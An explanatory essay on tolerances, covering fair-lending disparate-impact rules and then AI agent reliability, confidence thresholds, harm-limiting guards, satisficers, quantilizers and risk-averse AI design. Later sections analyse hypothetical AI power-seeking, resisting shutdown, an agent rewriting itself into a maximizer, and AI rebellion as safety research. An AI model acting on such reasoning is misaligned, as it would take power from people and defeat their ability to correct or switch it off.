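The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. Black and colleagues note that other courts have consistently found that it does, and the CFPB's rule can't overturn the act itself. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new reading. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban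 League and a Massachusetts group sued on October 29 to overturn the changes. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The Fair Housing Act separately covers mortgages, but generally not personal loans like Upstart's. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the act in 2015.

The rule also limits another route to fairer lending, the special purpose credit program, which offers better terms to a disadvantaged group. The act allows such programs, but the rule now bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The program Upstart proposed during the monitorship relied on applicants' neighborhoods instead.

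*US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use disparate impact under the act. The biggest effect may be on what lenders do without being sued. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said that routine inspections by regulators, more than lawsuits, made firms search for fairer models. One said that their firm would not review its models for discrimination at all without legal risk. Many lenders have therefore lost their main reason to search for fairer models.

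States can still require more. Leung (2026), writing for a compliance vendor, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that recognize disparate impact. New Jersey adopted a detailed rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. According to Romero (2026), the association claims that under the rule, someone challenging a lender doesn't have to show that a disparity is large or statistically meaningful, so a lender could not defend itself by passing the four-fifths rule. The association also argues that the safest way to comply would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when the suit was reported.

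The association also says that New Jersey makes home lenders prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, while federal law makes the challenger prove that one does. The difference matters most when the evidence is weak, such as when a test is too small to show whether a fairer model is accurate enough. The lender can then keep its current model under the federal approach but may lose the case under New Jersey's.

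## What does a tolerance mean for an agent that acts in many steps?

A credit model makes one prediction about each applicant, while an AI agent takes many actions in sequence, such as opening files, editing code and running tests, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its probability of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it needs to get about 99.99% of steps right.

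*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same relationship to work out how long a task an agent can handle. If the whole task must succeed with probability s, the longest feasible task has n steps:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Longest task at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 steps | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 68 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 223 | 10 |
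| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the improvement looks small on a test of single steps. The formula is only an approximation, since the same paper found that models' accuracy changes over the course of a task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

### Error correction and shared mistakes

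Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, but automatic tests catch 90% of these mistakes and the agent redoes those steps. About 0.1% of steps then stay wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. If the tests caught 99% of mistakes, the chance would rise to 99%.

Voting also helps. If three copies of a model each choose the next step and the majority wins, a mistake gets through only when at least two copies are wrong. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, that happens at about 0.03% of steps, and the chance of completing 100 steps is 97%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) combined voting with splitting the work into the smallest possible steps, which made each step easier. But its method requires someone to define the steps in advance, and finding a good division automatically is still an open problem.

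The copies also have to make different mistakes. If one step in 1,000 misleads every copy in the same way, the chance of completing 100 steps can't rise above about 90%, however many copies vote. Backup sensors in a car have the same weakness when fog blinds them all.

Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that make a small error early, such as using the wrong column of a table, and then build on it. Every later step can be correct given the one before, so the result is consistent but wrong, and testing each step separately may not reveal the error.

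If mistakes come in clusters, an agent can complete more tasks than its step accuracy suggests. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 1% of runs and then gets all 100 steps wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Its step accuracy is 99%, and it completes 99% of tasks rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful baseline but not an established law. It describes runs that either go well or go badly off course, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. A tolerance for an agent should therefore apply to whole tasks, and testers have to measure how often those tasks fail.

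### One success, or success every time?

Agents can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers often run each task several times. They report three measures:

- pass@1: the chance that a single attempt succeeds
- pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k: the chance that all k attempts succeed

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the standard estimates for a task with c successes in m runs. Testers average these estimates over all tasks. C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m.

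pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, its pass@1 is 67%. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six runs. All 20 include at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%. Only four of the 20 consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 20%.

A programmer who can test three solutions and keep one that works should look at pass@3. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs it to succeed every time, so pass^k is more relevant. For dangerous abilities, pass@k is the safer measure, because an attacker can keep trying. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a run of failures doesn't prove the chance of success is zero. After six failures in six attempts, the 95% upper bound on that chance is still 39%.

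The gap between the measures is large in practice. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, reports October figures for GLM-5.3-Flash. On 48 tasks where it should have gone ahead, the model succeeded at least once in 54% and all three times in 31%.

One agent failed all three attempts on 46% of the tasks. With the same 70% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded at least once on 97% of them and all three times on 34%. Its failures were concentrated on particular tasks, so extra attempts helped much less than if failures had been random. The agents did worst when they should have diverted the work instead of going ahead. Eleven of the 13 agents did not get any of those tasks right three times out of three.

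An agent that always succeeds may still take different steps each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this variation separately, because it makes an agent harder to audit and changes the ways the agent can fail.

### Task length at 50% and 80% reliability

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, reports how long a task an agent can complete at a given level of reliability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the agent on them and fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length here means how long the work takes a human expert, and agents usually finish much faster.

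The length of task an agent can be given depends on how reliable it must be. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also uses OpenAI's internal data, and his comparison implies that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about 12 minutes. A manager who can accept failure about half the time could therefore hand over tasks of two to four hours, while one who needs four successes in five could hand over only tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

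If agents had the same risk of failure in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or around 50 minutes here. The actual 80% horizon is much lower, which suggests that agents fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. METR found something similar with an older model, GPT-5. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

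Horizons are also much longer on benchmarks than in real work. Naam estimates that the best model in September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. The ratio falls to 33 when both figures are for the same models. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. Real assignments can also be impossible as written. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

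METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although many uses need at least that much reliability. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any length.

Even the 50% figures are now rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that errors in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but barely affected their growth rate. Difficulty for AI also doesn't always rise evenly with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports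 that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes.

People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed 80% success rate may be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the success rate of METR's human experts, and finds that time horizons then grow much more steeply. But a standard based on employees can also be harder to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own staff.

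### Answering only when confident enough

Developers can also write a tolerance into the agent itself. The simplest way is to have it answer only when it is confident enough. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" earns zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is above zero when:

p > c / (1 + c)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the developer sets the right-hand side equal to t and solves for the penalty:

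c = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is one point for a 50% target, three for 75% and nine for 90%. Most benchmarks have no penalty, so a model does best by guessing however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. They want established benchmarks to state a confidence target and the matching penalty in the instructions. (They list a penalty of two points for 75%, but that would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

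The method depends on estimating p well. If a model is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, it loses two points per answer on average under a 90% target, and it would do better not to answer. An underconfident model turns down work it could have done.

Models' confidence is an informative but imprecise guide to whether their answers are right. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) scored answers using the probabilities that models assigned to the words in them, and these scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.86. The scores can therefore help rank answers, but this result doesn't show that a score of 90% means a 90% chance of being right.

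Models also follow stated targets imperfectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B, without an instructed threshold, usually answered unless its confidence fell below about 39%. It responded to instructed thresholds but gave its own confidence too little weight. When the threshold rose by 10 percentage points, the model needed about 15 more points of confidence to be equally willing to answer. A developer who wants a 90% cutoff therefore has to check where the model actually stops answering.

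Training with a fixed penalty gives a model a single threshold, so a clinic and a trivia app would need different models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the user states, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

Such training also needs accurate grading. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer key may omit valid answers. If the grader rejects 5% of right answers, a model that is right 94% of the time will score only 89%. Training with a 90% target would then teach it to decline questions it should answer.

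An agent's equivalent of "I don't know" is to stop and ask. Its confidence target has to cover the whole task, because being 99% sure at each of 100 steps leaves a 37% chance of getting them all right. A confidence target also doesn't account for how much damage a mistake would do.

### Maximizing reward within a limit on harm

Another approach limits harm directly. The agent earns as much reward as it can while its expected harm stays below a limit d:

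maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

A common way to train an agent that acts in many steps is to subtract λ × C from R, where R is the total reward from a task, C is the total harm, and λ is the weight given to harm. The developer raises λ when average harm is above the limit and lowers it when average harm is below. The developer therefore chooses the limit first and finds the weight through training, whereas a clinic setting a decision threshold starts by choosing a weight for each error.

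The developer could instead limit the probability of harm, which may rule out different agents. Suppose one agent overpays an invoice by $100 in 5% of runs, while another sends $40,000 to a fraudster in one run in 10,000. Their expected losses are $5 and $4 per run, so both meet a $5 limit on expected harm. But a 1% limit on the probability of any loss would rule out the first agent, and a limit of one in 100,000 on the probability of losing more than $10,000 would rule out the second. A developer who is concerned about both frequent small losses and rare large ones therefore needs more than one limit.

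The agent or its developer must estimate the harm from every plan the agent might choose, including plans nobody has tried. Small errors in these estimates can have large effects because the agent searches for the plan with the most reward. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, of which 900 exceed the limit on harm. The estimates correctly label the 100 safe plans as safe, but they also label 45 of the unsafe plans (5%) as safe. If unsafe plans earn more reward, for instance because skipping checks saves time, the agent will choose one of those 45 every time. Testing the estimates on randomly chosen plans would not reveal how often they are wrong about the plans the agent prefers.

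### Blocking actions that might be too harmful

A separate guard can check each action the agent proposes and block it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) work out how such a guard could allow for its own uncertainty. The guard assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works and updates them using Bayes' rule as data come in.

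The true theory may not be the most probable one yet, but data from the real world rarely count strongly against it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its probability never falls below δ times its starting value, P(i*). It follows that the true probability of harm from an action is at most:

the largest value of (probability of a theory × chance of harm under that theory), divided by δ × P(i*)

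In this invented example, the true theory started with a probability of 20% and δ is 5%, so the divisor is 1%.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| B | 8% | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| C | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |

The average chance of harm, the sum of the products, is about 0.6%, so a guard that used the average would allow the action under a 1% limit. A cautious guard would use the bound, which is 0.6% / 1%, or 60%, and block the action. A tighter version of the bound ignores theories that the data have made too improbable, here those below 1%, and takes the worst chance of harm among the rest, which is 30%. The guard would still block the action until more data had ruled out theory C.

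These bounds hold even when new data depend on earlier events, as they do for an agent that changes its surroundings, whereas conformal risk control normally needs new cases to resemble the old ones. But the guard's theories have to include the true one, and its designers have to guess how probable that theory was at the start. If they guess too high, the guard may discard the true theory and allow a dangerous action, while a very low guess forces it to account for far-fetched theories and may make it block almost everything. The guarantee also assumes exact calculations, which are impractical with a realistic number of theories.

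The risks allowed by limits on single actions add up, as errors do. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 63%. A developer who wants a 1% limit for the whole task must divide it among the actions, much as aviation regulators divided their accident rate among failure conditions. The guard must also account for later actions, since copying a password may be harmless until the agent uses it ten steps later.

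### Mistakes that can't be undone

If an agent breaks a program, a programmer can usually restore the previous version, but nobody can restore a database after the agent deletes its only copy. Suppose it costs $2 of someone's time to approve an action, a mistake would cost L dollars, and the person would catch every mistake. The agent should then ask for approval when the chance of a mistake is above 2/L. That threshold is 10% for an edit that costs $20 to reverse and one in 100,000 for a deletion that would cost $200,000.

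No current confidence estimate is reliable enough to distinguish a one in 100,000 chance of error from a one in 1,000 chance. For irreversible actions, a fixed rule that the agent must always ask first, or has no permission to act, is therefore safer than an estimate. The rule should be in the software that controls the agent's access, because an agent can lose track of its instructions. *The Horizon Gap* notes that agents on long tasks compress their records to save space, and may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up yet.

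Developers can also make more actions reversible, for example by moving files to a recycling bin or holding payments for a day. This lowers the accuracy an agent needs on long tasks. If it can repair its mistakes at 97 of 100 steps, only the other three can do permanent damage. For a 99% chance of avoiding permanent damage, the agent needs about 99.7% accuracy at each of those three steps, instead of 99.99% at each of 100 irreversible steps.

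This works only if someone notices the mistake in time. If a company holds payments for a day but checks its accounts once a week, most of its agent's wrong payments will be irreversible by the time anyone sees them.

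## Is an agent safer if it is told to achieve only enough?

The boat-racing agent went in circles to maximize its score. Designers could try to avoid failures like this by building agents that aim only for a good enough score.

The usual formal version of this idea relies on expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the agent, and a plan's expected utility is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer takes the plan with the highest expected utility. An expected-utility satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a set level t:

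E[U] ≥ t

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes. Its threshold, t, is an expected utility of 9, so it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. A maximizer with the same utility would keep turning resources into paperclips for as long as it could.

A satisficer can also be less sensitive to errors in the proxy. Suppose 200 plans score high enough, and one of them has the highest score only because of a bug. A maximizer always chooses that plan, while a satisficer that picks at random among the 200 has a 1 in 200 chance of choosing it.

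### A satisficer may still maximize

The definition of a satisficer determines which plans are acceptable but not how to choose among them, so the random pick is an added rule. If any plan reaches the required level, the maximizer's plan does too, and a satisficer can choose it.

An agent told to achieve only enough is also free to build a maximizer or turn itself into one. Armstrong argues that an agent that can rewrite its own code might even find it easier to change one line and let the resulting maximizer work out the details than to work out a complicated plan itself. Telling the agent to break ties by choosing the least effort could therefore make things worse.

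A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally is on a game show and needs an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. If she became a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expected prize to 9.

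If Sally chose a whole strategy before the toss, she would not need to rewrite herself, but she would still have to choose the strategy a maximizer would, because no other strategy averages 9. With a level of 8.5, she could have left herself unchanged. A satisficer therefore differs from a maximizer only if its level is well below the best it can achieve, so a designer has to know roughly what that best is.

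### Enough on average, or almost certainly enough?

People also use "satisficer" for an agent that maximizes its chance of reaching a modest goal. This design has a different fault. In this invented example, someone wants ten paperclips, and the agent has three plans.

| Plan | Possible results | Expected paperclips | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a box | 95% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9.5 | 95% |
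| Buy a box, seize a warehouse and post armed guards | 99.99% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9.999 | 99.99% |
| Bet everything on a new kind of factory | 1% chance of a million, otherwise none | 10,000 | 1% |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips bets on the factory. One that maximizes its chance of getting ten paperclips seizes the warehouse, even though its goal is small, because each extra guard makes success slightly more likely. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes a more extreme case imagined by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI that has to prove a single mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing equipment to raise its chance of success.

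An expected-utility satisficer with a level of 9 accepts all three plans. Buying a box is enough, so it doesn't need to seize the warehouse, but nothing stops it from doing so. It may even choose the factory, which fails 99% of the time.

A designer can rule out the factory by counting no more than ten paperclips in any outcome. The factory is then worth only 0.1, while the other two plans keep their values. Combining this cap with a level of 9 removes both the reward for wild bets and the pressure for near-certainty. The warehouse is still acceptable because the score depends only on the number of paperclips, not on what the agent does to other people to get them.

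### Which choices are common among acceptable ones?

If a satisficer picks at random among acceptable plans, its safety depends on how many of those plans are harmful. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many kinds of agent, including satisficers, tend to stay alive and keep their options open for "most" utility functions.

The paper's simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry or he eats an apple. Take any utility function, such as one that values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0. The three numbers can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. The table shows in how many of the six an agent is more likely to survive than to die.

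| How the agent chooses | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, at least twice as many assignments favor survival as favor death. This is what "most" means in the theorem. The count covers the different ways of assigning the same set of values to outcomes, excluding ties. The factor is two because there are two ways to survive and one way to die. If staying alive led to 500 times as many outcomes as dying, the factor would be 500.

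This can happen even if the agent doesn't try hard. Averaged over the six assignments, all four agents survive two-thirds of the time, simply because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if changing its utility function can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Satisficers are retargetable because their choices depend only on the expected utilities of their options. For example, if death has a high value and the cherry a low one, swapping the two values makes the cherry acceptable and death unacceptable. The theorem also covers a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, but only if that distribution gives every outcome the same probability. A quantilizer that imitates people starts from a very uneven distribution, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

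### What the theorem doesn't show about trained systems

Developers don't assign values to outcomes at random, so the share of utility functions that favor survival isn't the probability that a trained system will resist being switched off. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* to an earlier theorem by Turner and other colleagues, which covered only optimal agents. He expects many of his points to apply to the theorem's extensions.

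He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these four options would lead him to commit a crime, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a criminal. His upbringing gave him his values, and adding more possible crimes to the list would not change them. An AI's training could similarly make some values much more likely than others.

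Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the options. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep. By the same counting argument, most utility functions would now favor going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same as being off, but then counting states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

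In these theorems, power means being able to achieve many different goals, and an agent could use it to help people. Staying switched on does not amount to taking over the world.

Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove anyone will build a dangerous agent, and that an agent trained on a reward may not end up pursuing it. Their case about trained systems is partly speculative and rests on another game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores rooms full of traps and treasure. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards can't send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores further will stay in the first room if the key there is worth more than a sword in another room, and leave if the values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable in this way.

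Thorstad's objections to using the theorem to predict what AI systems will do are strong, but they do less to defend satisficing as a safety measure. If designers already trust training to produce good values, they have less need for a satisficer. If they don't, lowering the level the agent must reach makes more plans acceptable without making the agent prefer the harmless ones.

### Steering toward a range

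Another design gives the agent an upper limit as well as a lower one, and uses the remaining freedom to choose safer actions. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call this target an aspiration, meaning a range for the expected total of one or more measures. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

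The agent starts by working out which expected totals it could still reach after each action. Suppose it should make 9 to 11 paperclips on average, and it must first choose a machine. With the large machine it could go on to average anything from 12 to 20, and with the small one anything from 4 to 8. Neither machine alone can meet the target, so the agent combines them:

1. It moves the target just far enough to fit each machine. The range becomes 12 to 14 for the large machine and 6 to 8 for the small one.
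2. It finds probabilities that bring the average back to the original target. Here it must choose each machine half the time, because halfway between 12–14 and 6–8 is 9–11.
3. It picks a machine at random with those probabilities and remembers the matching range. Say it gets the large machine, so its target is now 12 to 14.
4. It sees what happens and adjusts the target again. Suppose the machine is equally likely to run well, allowing averages of 16 to 24, or badly, allowing 8 to 16. The agent then aims for 16 to 18 in the first case and 8 to 10 in the second, which average out to 12 to 14.

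The agent repeats these steps until the task ends. Dima and colleagues prove that it will meet any feasible target this way, provided its model of its surroundings is correct, the number of possible situations is finite and no situation can recur. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations.

The guarantee covers only the average across attempts. An agent whose machine runs well aims for 16 to 18 paperclips, even though the person wanted 9 to 11. The upper limit still makes extreme totals unlikely. Since the number of paperclips can't be negative, an agent that averages at most 11 has at most an 11-in-a-million chance of making a million or more. An ordinary satisficer has no such limit. Designers can also cap the probability of an accident directly by including its occurrence as one of the measures.

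Seizing the warehouse would still fall within the target range, because it produces ten paperclips. To discourage such plans, Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for choosing between actions that meet the target. One is how unpredictable the agent could make the world after the action if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. An agent with a warehouse and armed guards would score badly on this. Another is how far the agent's behavior departs from what people normally do. These criteria are proxies too, so the agent should favor actions that score well on them instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

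These criteria are the strongest answer to Turner and Tadepalli, because their theorem covers agents that consider only expected utility. Randomness alone is a weaker answer. Dima and colleagues argue that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That may be true of an elaborate plot, but if most ways of making ten paperclips involve the agent staying switched on, a randomly chosen way usually will too.

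These experiments do not yet show whether the criteria work. Dima and colleagues ran their main numerical tests on random decision trees with two actions at each step, and measured how much computation the method needs as the number of measures grows. The tests did not compare how much harm different agents cause.

### Setting the level too high

A satisfaction level that the agent can't reach causes a different problem. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learner that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The learner scores each option by multiplying the share of past trials it has spent on that option by how far the option's average payoff is above or below the satisfaction level.

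Suppose one lever gives an average reward of 0.6 and another gives 0.5. With an aspiration level of 0.55, only the first lever has a positive score, so the learner settles on it. With a level of 0.8, which neither lever reaches on average, both scores are negative, and using a lever more makes its score worse. The learner therefore keeps switching and ends up using the worse lever 40% of the time. Simon proposed lowering the aspiration level when good options are hard to find, but a designer who lets an agent do this also lets it decide what counts as enough.

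### Thresholds in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to a language model as it writes, without retraining it. The method, SITAlign, makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping their expected harmlessness above a threshold. At each step, it takes the most likely next words, estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be with each one, and gives harmlessness more weight if the answer risks falling below the threshold. It also penalizes word choices that differ too much from the model's usual ones.

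To find a possible threshold, the researchers scored answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0 and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 rated over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless. On one safety dataset, SITAlign met its harmlessness threshold and beat the best earlier method by 22.3% in GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness.

A hospital does the same when it requires 95% sensitivity and then picks the model with the fewest false alarms. This approach is useful when two goals conflict, but the system still maximizes helpfulness, so errors in the helpfulness score matter as much as before. The harmlessness threshold applies to an expected score, so some answers can fall below it, and up to a tenth of those above −12 may still be harmful.

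### Risk-averse agents

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) instead proposes keeping the AI a maximizer but training it to value each extra dollar or computer less than the last. Such an AI would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average.

The aim is to make rebellion unattractive to an AI with bad goals. Suppose x dollars are worth 1 − e^(−x/100) to the AI, a formula that fits the $40 example. This value never exceeds 1. If a successful rebellion would bring practically unlimited money and a failed one nothing, rebelling with a 90% chance of success is worth 0.9, so the AI would prefer a guaranteed payment of just over $230. Even at a 99.99% chance of success, a guaranteed payment of about $921 would be enough.

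No payment would be enough to deter an AI that was certain to succeed in a rebellion. Forethought acknowledges that the argument fails for AIs powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success, and sees the approach as a safeguard for earlier systems. The AI must also believe that people will pay. And although a risk-averse agent would refuse to bet on the paperclip factory, it would still prefer to have its paperclips guarded if it could do so without giving anything up.

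Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to have this attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character and trained four language models to behave like it. The models never saw the format of the test questions during training, but they did about as well as models trained directly on that format. In unfamiliar situations, two of the four did better than their directly trained counterparts. These results are encouraging for choices in a test, but a real opportunity to seize power would be much further from anything in the training.

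### Is it reasonable to settle for less?

Philosophers have a more basic objection to satisficing, which is that it lets people choose a worse option when a better one requires no extra sacrifice. A doctor who can cure five patients as easily as four seems to do wrong by curing only four, even if four would be good enough. The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in 2006 that satisficing would also let people go out of their way to prevent a better result, as long as what remained was good enough.

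The American philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing in the 1980s. He describes someone who has had a good lunch and turns down a free snack in the afternoon. The person would enjoy the snack and it would do no harm, but he is fine as he is. Slote considers this reasonable, and thinks that having enough can itself be a reason to refuse more. Critics reply that the person must have some other motive, such as a dislike of excess, which makes refusing the best choice for him after all.

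Slote's example is persuasive partly because the person gives up only his own pleasure. The doctor is much harder to excuse, because the fifth patient bears the loss. Slote did extend his view to helping others, with the case of a hotel manager who gives a stranded family the first suitable cabin instead of looking for the best one. But looking for a better cabin would take the manager some effort.

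The case for satisficing in AI doesn't depend on whether Bradley's objection is right. The objection assumes that one option really is better, whereas a designer uses a satisficer because the option with the higher score may be worse. The objection does apply when the score is reliable. If two cancer-screening programs cost the same and large trials show that one finds more cancers with no more false alarms, a hospital has no good reason to buy the other, even if both meet its minimum.

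## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A satisficer may choose any plan that scores high enough, so its designers can't say how likely it is to choose a harmful one. A quantilizer limits this likelihood by picking at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy objective. The base distribution is a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how often people would take each action in the agent's place.

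Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer based on human behavior as a compromise between a person and a maximizer. The score steers it toward better actions than people usually choose, while the base distribution keeps it away from things people would almost never do. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more useful as a theoretical tool than as a practical design.

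### An example with ten actions

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten the waiting list at its skin clinic. The proxy objective is the number of patients who come off the list this month. The base distribution, D, describes how often hospital managers would choose each action, and q is 0.1.

| Action | Patients off the list | Of these, still needing care | Managers (D) | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
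| Delete the list | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Drop anyone who misses one phone call | 900 | 500 | 0.9% | 9% |
| Run weekend clinics | 400 | 0 | 4% | 40% |
| Hire a temporary dermatologist | 350 | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| Sort referrals with software | 300 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Send appointment reminders | 200 | 0 | 15% | 0 |
| Extend weekday hours | 150 | 0 | 15% | 0 |
| Refill canceled appointments | 100 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
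| Write to family doctors | 50 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

The agent goes down the ranking until it has collected 10% of the managers' probability. The top four actions add up to exactly 10%, so each becomes ten times as likely and the agent never takes the others. If q were 0.15, the agent would also need half of the 10% on the fifth action, sorting referrals, and would take that action with a probability of 5/15, or 33%.

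A maximizer would delete the list every time. The quantilizer deletes it 1% of the time, which is still ten times as often as the managers would. On average, it removes 371 patients who no longer need care, compared with about 150 for the managers and none for the maximizer.

### Why the harm is limited

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and C(a) the harm the action does, which is zero or more. Actions above the cutoff have a probability of D(a)/q, an action at the cutoff has at most that, and those below have none. The proof takes two lines:

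Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q for every action a

Σ Q(a) × C(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × C(a) / q

The left side of the second line is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is the base distribution's expected harm divided by q. A 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times as harmful on average as the people it is based on, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In the clinic example, the managers' choices leave 9.5 patients without care on average, and the quantilizer's leave 95. The ratio is exactly 10 because both harmful actions are in the top 10%.

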